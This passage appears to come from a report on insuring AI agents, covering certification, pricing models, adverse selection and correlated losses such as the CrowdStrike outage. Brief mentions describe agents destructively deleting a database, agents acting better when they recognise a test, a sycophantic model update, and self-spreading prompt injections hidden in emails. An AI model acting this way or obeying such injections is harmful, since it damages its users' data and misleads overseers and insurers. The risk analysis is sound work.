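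Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first compares the company's safeguards with the standard and helps close any gaps, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. AIUC then runs thousands of simulated attacks on the live system, modelled on real incidents, while an outside auditor collects evidence about safeguards and policies. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether the company passes. But the audit firm Schellman describes its job as collecting evidence, reporting and giving guidance, and leaves issuing the certificate to AIUC.

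The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and all the controls are audited again each year. This schedule suits agents better than a yearly questionnaire because a company may change its agent's model or tools at any time. But a change made the day after a test could go untested for three months.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs sells software for voice agents that answer customers' questions, make sales and book appointments. It says it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for such agents, and that more than three million of them run on its platform. It has published much more about the tests than about the insurance.

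| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| What did AIUC test? | 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including invented answers, data leaks and hidden instructions |
| How often does it repeat the tests? | Every quarter, with a full audit each year |
| Who pays the claims? | Established insurers, which ElevenLabs doesn't name |
| What does the policy cover? | Financial loss from hallucinations, and data leakage |
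| What are the limit, retention and exclusions? | Not public |

The description of the cover comes from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. The policy's wording could be narrower than this description.

The 5,835 tests average about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed all 417 in one category, their true failure rate on tests of that kind could be about 0.7%. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that its agents are robust, but it gives no pass rate.

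It is also unclear whose losses the policy covers. ElevenLabs tells business customers that they can now insure against an agent giving someone wrong information, but it invites them to get their own agents certified too. It says agents built on its platform are already up to 75% of the way to certification. The Italian property website Immobiliare.it got its agent certified in four weeks. A customer without its own certificate should ask whether the policy names it as an insured or protects only ElevenLabs.

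AIUC itself warned the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has set up its agent properly. For example, two companies could use the same certified voice software, but one might let it read opening hours aloud while the other lets it change bank details.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the best available guide to coverage limits. It reports that standalone AI policies currently offer up to $50 million, but are expensive, hard to obtain and often narrow. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells such insurance, and Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani are co-authors. The others include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers, but only Trout necessarily endorses every claim.

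### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC similarly earns more if more companies pass.

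AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test properly, but how strong it is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Established insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and if they pay all the claims, AIUC would lose future business over a bad certificate but would not pay the claim. A buyer could reasonably ask AIUC what share of the losses it carries.

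Zeltser, who has long experience of security certifications, raises two further problems. A company chooses its own auditor, so auditors may compete by making audits quick and easy. It also chooses which agent to submit, and could certify a harmless one while running a riskier one elsewhere. A customer should check that the certificate covers the agent, tools and model version it will use, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

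### Liability cover and performance guarantees

Other specialist products pay in different circumstances. Armilla sells liability cover, which pays only after someone outside the company makes a claim. The policy may also require that the AI system performed worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Munich Re sells performance guarantees, under which it agrees with the buyer how accurate the system should be and pays if the measured accuracy falls short, whether or not anyone sues.

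Suppose a guarantee allows a refund agent to get 0.1% of its decisions wrong, and the error rate rises to 0.3% because the agent has begun paying customers too much. The guarantee should pay for this, but liability cover probably wouldn't, because overpaid customers have no reason to sue the shop.

If the agent instead gives one customer's bank details to a thief, the customer may well sue, and liability cover is meant for such claims. The guarantee would pay nothing, because one mistake in 200,000 decisions hardly changes the error rate. It would also be of little use to a company like PocketOS, whose agent did its damage with a single command. Liability cover might help with claims from the car rental firms that lost their bookings, but not with PocketOS's own costs.

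Trout and colleagues expect guarantees to become a smaller part of the market. That would make sense for agents, because their worst failures are often single actions.

### Why past claims may mislead

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but Trout and colleagues argue that claims involving agents go out of date too quickly. They cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Lawsuits can take years, so by the time an insurer knows what a failure cost, the insured company may have replaced the agent that caused it.

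An insurer relying on old claims data might overestimate how often AI fails and underestimate the largest losses. AIUC's own analysis of public reports found that AI incidents grew by about 100% a year between 2023 and 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The paper acknowledges that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

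Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test the agent a company is using now. Running it through realistic tasks would show how often it fails, and red teaming would show how much damage a failure could do. Past claims would still help insurers estimate costs, since a data leak costs much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it.

The case against using old claims is convincing, but it doesn't show that tests predict losses well. An agent may recognise a test and behave better than usual, and a company that knows the tests can prepare for them. Nobody has published a comparison of agents' test scores with later insurance claims.

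Trout and colleagues offer a precedent from nuclear power. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated one every 20,000. So insurers can sometimes price a rare risk without a long history of claims. But this is one success identified afterwards, and AI agents, unlike reactors, change every few months.

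### A price for a refund agent

Suppose an American retailer's agent makes 200,000 refund decisions a year and gets 0.1% of them, or 200, wrong. The retailer catches 80% of these errors before any money leaves, so it pays 40 wrong refunds. At $150 each, the expected loss is $6,000 a year.

Suppose there is also a 1-in-200 chance each year that criminals steer the agent into sending them $2 million over a weekend. This raises the expected loss by $10,000, to $16,000.

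Trout and colleagues' pricing formula multiplies the likely cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers will have losses at the same time. Finally, it divides the result by one minus the profit margin. With no adjustments and a 20% margin, the retailer would pay $20,000.

Testers could measure the 0.1% error rate fairly well with tens of thousands of realistic tests, but they would learn little about the chance of the disaster. A yearly chance of 1 in 200, spread over 200,000 decisions, is 1 in 40 million per decision, and testers would need about 120 million runs without a disaster to show that the rate was no higher. If the true yearly chance were 1 in 50, the disaster would add $40,000 to the expected yearly loss instead of $10,000, and the test results would probably look the same.

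A retention makes this worse for the insurer. If the retailer pays the first $100,000 of each event, the insurer won't pay for any of the small errors, since all 40 together cost only $6,000. Its expected payment is a 1-in-200 chance of $1.9 million, or $9,500. The routine tests would then have measured only the part of the risk that the retailer keeps.

Red teaming and checking permissions are more useful here. If the payment service stops all refunds after $20,000 in a day, a weekend of bad refunds costs at most $40,000 instead of $2 million, whatever the agent does. The insurer can confirm that cap without knowing how often attacks will happen.

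### Pricing from action records

An agent's own records are another source of evidence. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to price cover from the list of actions an agent takes during a task and what the customer stands to lose. The potential loss matters because the same command to change a file might be harmless on a test system but very expensive at a bank.

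Their software first sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The software multiplies the score for how hard the action is to undo by a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that is easy to undo gets a low total. The score for the whole task combines the average of the action totals with the highest ones.

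Fixed rules turn that score into a probability of a claim and a likely size of loss. The expected insurance payment is:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how clearly the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the retention, C is the limit, and E is the average over possible losses. For example, suppose a policy has a $10,000 retention, a $100,000 limit and a 10% customer's share. If there is a 1% chance of a $60,000 loss and v is 0.9, the expected payment is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $405.

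This method would have given the PocketOS deletion a high score, because Railway's API removed the data immediately. Railway later added a 48-hour delay, which should lower the score for the same command. The method is less suited to theft. Xu and colleagues assume that read-only actions can't cause an insured loss, but an attack like EchoLeak could send data out in what looks like a request for a web page. If the software classed that request as read-only, the theft would add nothing to the risk score.

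Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real records of coding agents. They used 10,037 public security incidents to check that they had included the main types of loss, and 31 public cases to set the amounts. In the simulation, charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from action records cut the average error to $569.

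That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of rules produced both the prices and the "correct" losses. The method also priced each task using the record of that task, whereas an insurer has to quote before the work begins. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present their results as evidence for comparing pricing methods, not as final insurance rates.

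A separate test on 5,000 coding records measured how well the scores identified risky runs. Given one risky run and one that wasn't risky, the score would rank the risky one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached about 68%, but Xu and colleagues preferred the simpler score because an insurer could explain it to a customer.

On the real coding records, the average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72% when an agent was stopped for human review only if the expected saving exceeded the cost of the check. This rule sent 18.8% of tasks for review, while a panel of AI reviewers had to send 51.3% to get the same protection. These savings also depend on estimated losses, but they suggest that a company could concentrate its checks on a minority of tasks.

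Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer usually ran short of money unless it charged extra for the worst losses, which drove some customers away. The retailer's policy shows why accurate prices weren't enough. Suppose 200 such retailers each pay $20,000, with no retention. The insurer collects $4 million and expects to spend $1.2 million on small errors. It can afford one $2 million disaster but not two, and two or more would happen in about a quarter of years even if the disasters were unrelated. A fault in a model that many of the retailers share could cause far more disasters.

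Xu and colleagues also limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. An insurer can compare thousands of refund tasks, but not the work of an agent allowed to do anything.

### Who buys, and what happens afterwards

Adverse selection occurs when the customers most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. Suppose two companies run similar-looking agents, but one can expect to lose $10,000 a year and the other $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge both $30,000. The lower-risk company would probably decline, leaving the insurer with a customer whose expected losses exceed the premium.

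In Xu and colleagues' simulation, charging every customer the same price made lower-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms got a subsidy of up to $55,000. As the lower-risk customers left, the price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial firms. The dollar amounts are simulated, but the mechanism is known from other kinds of insurance.

Knowing which model a customer uses isn't enough to prevent this. Trout and colleagues cite research in which testers could extract far more copyrighted text from some models than from others of similar ability and age, apparently because their developers' safeguards differed. Test results and permission settings could help insurers offer careful companies a lower price. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

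Moral hazard is the danger that people take less care once they have insurance. If the retailer cut its checking staff and caught only 50% of errors instead of 80%, its expected loss from small errors would rise from $6,000 to $15,000. A retention discourages this because the retailer would bear the increase. It does less to discourage carelessness about a $2 million disaster because the insurer would pay 95% of the loss.

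An insurer can also make claim payments depend on the company keeping up its controls. Trout and colleagues suggest using certification this way, and note that a lapse could give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. That is a serious risk for a company that changes its agent every few weeks. Before buying a policy, the company should ask which changes it must report and whether the insurer could refuse a claim over a lapse that had nothing to do with the loss.

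A buyer should look just as closely at exclusions for faults in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding these faults, including hallucinations that originate in the model, to protect insurers from many claims at once. Such an exclusion could remove much of the value of a policy sold as hallucination cover. The insurer would blame the model, the customer would blame its own instructions or data, and without good records neither could prove the cause.

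### What underwriters ask about agents

Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter should find out. Their co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, though the list is a recommendation and not a survey of current practice. The main questions include:

- Does the agent recommend actions or carry them out, and how much do people supervise it?
- Does it deal with customers or only with staff?
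- What can it reach, and what limits its access and its rate of activity?
- Can the company return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong?
- What do the records of tests, incidents and near misses contain?
- How often do supervisors overrule the agent?

The last answer needs care. A supervisor who never overrules an agent may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading.

Trout and colleagues also suggest asking whether the person in charge can explain the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: handling untrusted material, reading private data, and either communicating externally or making important internal changes. The rule resembles Willison's test for data theft but also covers harmful actions.

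The retailer's refund agent would fail the rule because it reads strangers' emails, looks up their orders and sends money. An agent like the one at PocketOS could pass if it never read anything from outsiders, yet it could still delete a live database. The rule is therefore useful for starting a conversation about permissions, but it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a customer.

Answers on a form also go out of date, and customers often get them wrong. Trout and colleagues want cloud companies and model suppliers to give insurers regular data on which model version a customer uses, how often its agent takes high-impact actions and whether human checks happen as planned. An insurer could then notice that a customer service agent had begun giving financial advice. But the same data could help the insurer refuse a claim, so customers should know what their suppliers will share.

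### Whether insurers' requirements reduce losses

Trout and colleagues look for evidence in cyber insurance by comparing the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups. The loss ratio is the share of premiums spent on claims and legal defence. In figures running to 2024, the quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29%, more than 20 percentage points below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that careful selection, required controls and security advice all reduce claims.

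The figures can't establish that. Sorting insurers by their results guarantees that the best quarter of them looks better than the rest, even if luck explains much of the difference. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio without making anyone safer, by charging more, covering less or turning away risky customers.

A German survey is more relevant because it measured losses. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with. A better test would follow similar companies before and after their insurers began to require a particular control.

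Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt whether cyber insurers improve security. Insurance may encourage crime if it makes victims more able to pay ransoms. Competition also limits what insurers can demand, since a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 by requiring a second proof of identity at login sooner. With cyber insurance prices falling, insurers may again find it hard to be strict.

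The objection about crime doesn't apply to an agent that deletes a database by accident. Fire and medicine may be better precedents for accidents. In 1894, US property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment and wrote safety standards that later became part of building codes. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a project that studied old claims to find safer methods, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment presumably helped too, but many specialists give the project much of the credit.

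In both efforts, people had years to learn what worked. Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device for preventing electrical fires in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999. AIUC may revise its standard every quarter to keep up with new models and attacks. That speed is necessary, but it could give insurers little time to find out whether a control reduces claims before the requirement changes.

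## The CrowdStrike outage and the risk of one model failing at many companies

AIUC tests one agent at a time, but many insured agents run on the same few models. One cause could therefore produce losses at many policyholders at once, a danger insurers call accumulation. No AI model is known to have caused a large insured loss of this kind, so the best precedent is an accident with ordinary software that involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world the same day.

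### What the outage cost

The update was for Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting threats on individual computers. The insurance broker INSURICA reports that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It found that 125 of them lost an average of about $43 million each.

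A company's loss depended heavily on what it used its computers for. The six airlines in the group lost about $143 million each, while the affected manufacturers lost about $6 million each. Manufacturers lost $36 million in total, which implies that only about six of the 130 in the group had any direct loss.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Worldwide estimates were similar. Gorelick (2024) reported estimates of $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers. These were early estimates, not totals of claims paid. Coalition's model gave an upper bound of $960 million for US policyholders, or at most $270 million if the outage had reached fewer systems, according to InsurTech Insights' *Cyber Insurance Market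 Poised for Innovation and Growth Following CrowdStrike Outage*.

CyberCube estimated that insured losses from the outage could reach $1.5 billion. It thought the outage might be the largest single cyber insurance loss so far, but that it did "not come close" to the losses that leading insurers hold capital to cover (Insurance Journal, *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says*, 2024). The $1.5 billion is about a tenth of the premiums that cyber insurers collected in 2025. Beazley kept its profit forecast despite a potential loss of $80 million to $120 million (PYMNTS, *Cyber Insurers Escape Impact of CrowdStrike Outage*). A year later, people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible but the event as a "close call" (Insurance Insider US, *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*).

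### Why insurers paid so little

Waiting periods saved insurers a lot of money. CrowdStrike released a fix quickly, and Insurance Business' *CrowdStrike* reports that many organisations recovered before their waiting periods, typically 4 to 12 hours, ended. Suppose a company lost $100,000 an hour for 10 hours and had an eight-hour waiting period. Many policies would pay for only the last two hours, or $200,000 before any retention. Coalition says it covers the outage from its start once the waiting period has passed, which would bring the payment to $1 million. If the company had recovered after seven hours, neither kind of policy would have paid anything.

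Because the outage had no attacker, a cyber policy had to cover system failure to pay out. Most, but not all, cyber policies had added this cover by 2024, according to Rough Notes' *What does “CrowdStrike” portend*. Joanna Grant of the law firm Fenchurch Law expected many affected policyholders to lack it (Insurance Business' *Policy disputes in the wake of the CrowdStrike outage*). Ordinary business interruption insurance was little help because it usually requires physical damage, as Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains. Large companies also had high retentions, and limits that were low compared with their possible losses.

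Insurers can't count on the same protection if a shared AI model fails. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers that its customers operated themselves. Most companies use a model that runs on its provider's servers, so they would usually claim for an outage under supplier cover, the wording of which varies widely between policies. If a model keeps running but behaves badly, there may be no outage, in which case a waiting period wouldn't protect the insurer and business interruption cover wouldn't help the policyholder. The claims would be for lost data, stolen records and customers' lawsuits.

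### How agents could fail together

A provider can change the behaviour of many companies' agents with one update. Trout and colleagues give the example of a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI intended to make the model more agreeable. Many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it a week later. The same change might lead an agent that handles refunds to approve more claims. OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone at once, which is easier than repairing millions of crashed computers, but doing so wouldn't recover money or data that agents had already lost.

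A provider can also withdraw a model, or a government can restrict it. In June 2026, the US barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a New York Times report that Trout and colleagues cite. CyberCube's *Machine State of Mind* (2026) treats the loss of access to AI as a separate risk that can disrupt a business the way a cyber incident does. Insurers might argue that a model withdrawn on purpose hasn't failed, so a company that depends on a model should check whether its supplier cover includes deliberate shutdowns.

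Prompt injections could spread by themselves. For example, a hidden instruction in an email could tell a company's assistant to copy it into every reply, and the recipients' assistants may then do the same. The attack keeps growing only if each affected assistant infects more than one other on average. At the 3% success rate in Gray Swan's competition, each would have to reach at least 34 others. But an attacker would choose a better instruction, and at a 50% success rate, reaching three would be enough. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that spread this way, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss.

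Many agents also share the software around the model, so choosing a different model wouldn't protect a company from flaws in that software. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software. Others have reported weaknesses in MCP, the standard that Railway and many other companies use to connect agents to tools.

Agents can fail together by influencing one another, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to each other's sales. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents each correctly judged the same message to be a scam, but then became overconfident because they agreed with each other instead of checking independently. Trout and colleagues think no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

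A court ruling could cause losses at many insurers without any technical failure if it made companies liable for a type of harm they had not expected to pay for. Trout and colleagues say unexpected changes in the law helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues write that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They cite Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which estimates that Anthropic has 40% of the business market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total.

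Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. It asked how they divided their AI work among models, weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked them against published financial results where it could. The 88% is therefore an estimate of how companies divide their spending rather than a count of deployments, and a few heavy users could account for much of it. It is even less useful to an insurer assessing agents, because Menlo classed only 16% of large companies' deployments as true agents. Menlo has also invested in Anthropic, which it estimates is the market leader.

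The share can change quickly. A few months earlier, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, for a total of 77%. Langfuse (2025), a company whose software monitors AI applications, put Anthropic at 7.3% and found that use was spreading beyond those three. Its figures come from its customers, who may differ from the large companies Menlo surveyed.

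Trout and colleagues acknowledge that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same three providers. The evidence shows that spending is concentrated, but an insurer would have to ask its customers which models they use. It should also ask about the largest provider separately, since a fault at one company wouldn't normally affect the other two. On Menlo's figures, a fault at the largest would expose 40% of the market, rather than the 88% held by all three.

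### Where permissions and tasks limit the damage

Even 40% would overstate the likely losses, because customers of the same supplier don't all suffer equally. CrowdStrike had about 20% of its market and worked with half of the Fortune 500, according to S&P Global. The outage caused direct losses at only a quarter of the Fortune 500 and affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide.

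Differences between agents should have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and an update makes it more likely to delete things that block its work. At 700, the agent can only answer questions. Another 250 let their agents delete data but can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Only the remaining 50 could permanently lose data. Narrow permissions would also limit how far an injection spreads, since an agent that can't send messages can't pass it on.

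Permissions would make little difference if the provider withdrew the model. All 1,000 companies would lose their agents on the same day, and the damage would depend on how urgent the work was and whether staff could take over. Failures at a few companies could also harm many others that rely on them. CyberCube noted that many of CrowdStrike's customers were companies that others depend on. If one of the 50 companies that allow permanent deletion were a hosting company like Railway, thousands of businesses might lose data.

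Trout and colleagues say most developers keep a backup model from another provider ready. This should work well in an outage, when the main model has obviously stopped. It is less useful when the main model's behaviour changes, because someone has to notice the change before switching. Companies also need to run the same tests on the backup as on the main model before relying on it.

### Ten thousand policies and one shared event

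Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay for 100 losses, or $100 million.

If the losses are independent, the total will stay close to the average of $100 million. Its standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $10 million. Even in the worst year out of 200, the insurer would pay less than $130 million.

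Now suppose half of each policy's risk comes from a single event, such as a fault in a model that all the customers use. Each policy has a 0.5% chance of a separate loss, and there is a 0.5% chance that the shared event hits everyone. The expected total is still almost $100 million, but losses reach $10 billion in one year out of 200. The standard deviation rises to about $700 million.

An insurer could easily miss this in its claims data. In a year without the shared event, it would pay about $50 million, half the true average. There is a 95% chance that 10 years would pass without the event, and by then the insurer might have cut its prices because the business looked profitable.

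Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to estimate the losses expected once in 100 or once in 250 years. Here, the 1-in-100-year loss is only about $70 million, because the shared event is expected less than once in 100 years, but the 1-in-250-year loss is about $10 billion. If differences in permissions and tasks confined the shared event to 5% of policyholders, it would cost about $500 million.

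The insurer also has to be able to pay claims. If investors wanted 5% a year for keeping $10 billion available, that would cost $500 million a year, or $50,000 per policy, on top of an expected loss of about $10,000. A 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, suggests that few customers would accept such a price. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of the business leaders surveyed wanted insurance for generative AI and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, but an extra 10% would cover very little of the cost of capital in this example.

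Leung and colleagues list independent losses as one of six conditions that make a risk insurable. Of the obstacles to insuring AI that they studied, they consider only dependence on a few models genuinely new. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but could not easily price a provider's mistake that hit many customers.

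### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Insurers, AI companies and governments could divide the $10 billion in several ways.

| Remedy | Who would bear the shared loss | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for widespread events | Policyholders | The entire shared loss |
| Shared limit of $1 billion | The insurer up to $1 billion, then policyholders | 90% of each policyholder's loss |
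| Reinsurance | Reinsurers, up to the amount the insurer bought | Losses above that amount, and any cause the reinsurer excludes |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, up to the money they put in | Losses above that amount, and events outside the bond's definition |
| Developers' mutual | AI developers jointly | Losses for which no developer is liable |
| State backstop | Taxpayers, above a threshold | Losses below the threshold that private insurers exclude |

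The simplest remedy for insurers is an exclusion, like the one Trout and colleagues recommend for faults in the underlying model. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters (republished by Carrier Management) that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for a single model or platform that causes losses at many organisations. Such an exclusion would remove a policyholder's cover for the event it can do least to prevent. The policyholder might also not know for weeks whether the exclusion applied, because that depends on what happened at other companies. An exclusion should therefore state how many companies must be affected for an event to count as "widespread" and who has to prove it.

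An insurer could keep some cover in place by using a shared limit. In this example, the insurer would pay each policyholder $100,000 of its $1 million loss. But a policyholder would receive the full $1 million if few others were affected, so it couldn't know beforehand how much its cover was worth. Lowering the limits on individual policies isn't enough on its own, because even with a limit of $1 million per policy, the total here would still be $10 billion.

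Reinsurers can hold the same money against an AI failure as against earthquakes and storms, because these risks are unrelated. This should be cheaper than setting aside $10 billion for AI alone. But a reinsurer may cover many insurers whose customers use the same model. It also has to consider losses outside cyber insurance. CyberCube expects AI losses to reach nearly every kind of business insurance, so one faulty model could bring claims under cyber, errors and omissions, and property policies at the same time.

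Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes to pay claims. These bonds can raise money from outside the insurance industry, but they are expensive because the full amount has to be in the trust from the start. Trout and colleagues estimate that they make up about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors would also know much less about an AI model's faults than its developer does, so they would probably want a higher return.

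Trout and colleagues also suggest that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear power companies have one, and they have reason to watch one another's safety because they share the cost of an accident. AI developers would have the same incentive. But there are only a few large developers, so a handful of competitors would have to pay for a catastrophe at one of them, and a weakness common to all their models could cause losses for every member at once. The mutual would mainly cover what its members owed to others. If a developer's contract said it wasn't responsible for customers' lost income, those customers would need their own insurance.

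Trout and colleagues see a role for the government in covering the largest disasters. US law divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly covers roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. The US also supports terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects whose lenders required the cover. The government programme brought insurers back, although Trout and colleagues cite evidence that its subsidy encourages people to take less care.

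A government backstop for AI might not help in the 10,000-policy example. Trout and colleagues believe private insurers could cope with disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars and would reserve government support for larger ones. A $10 billion failure could therefore be too small for government support, and the affected companies' insurers might already have excluded it.
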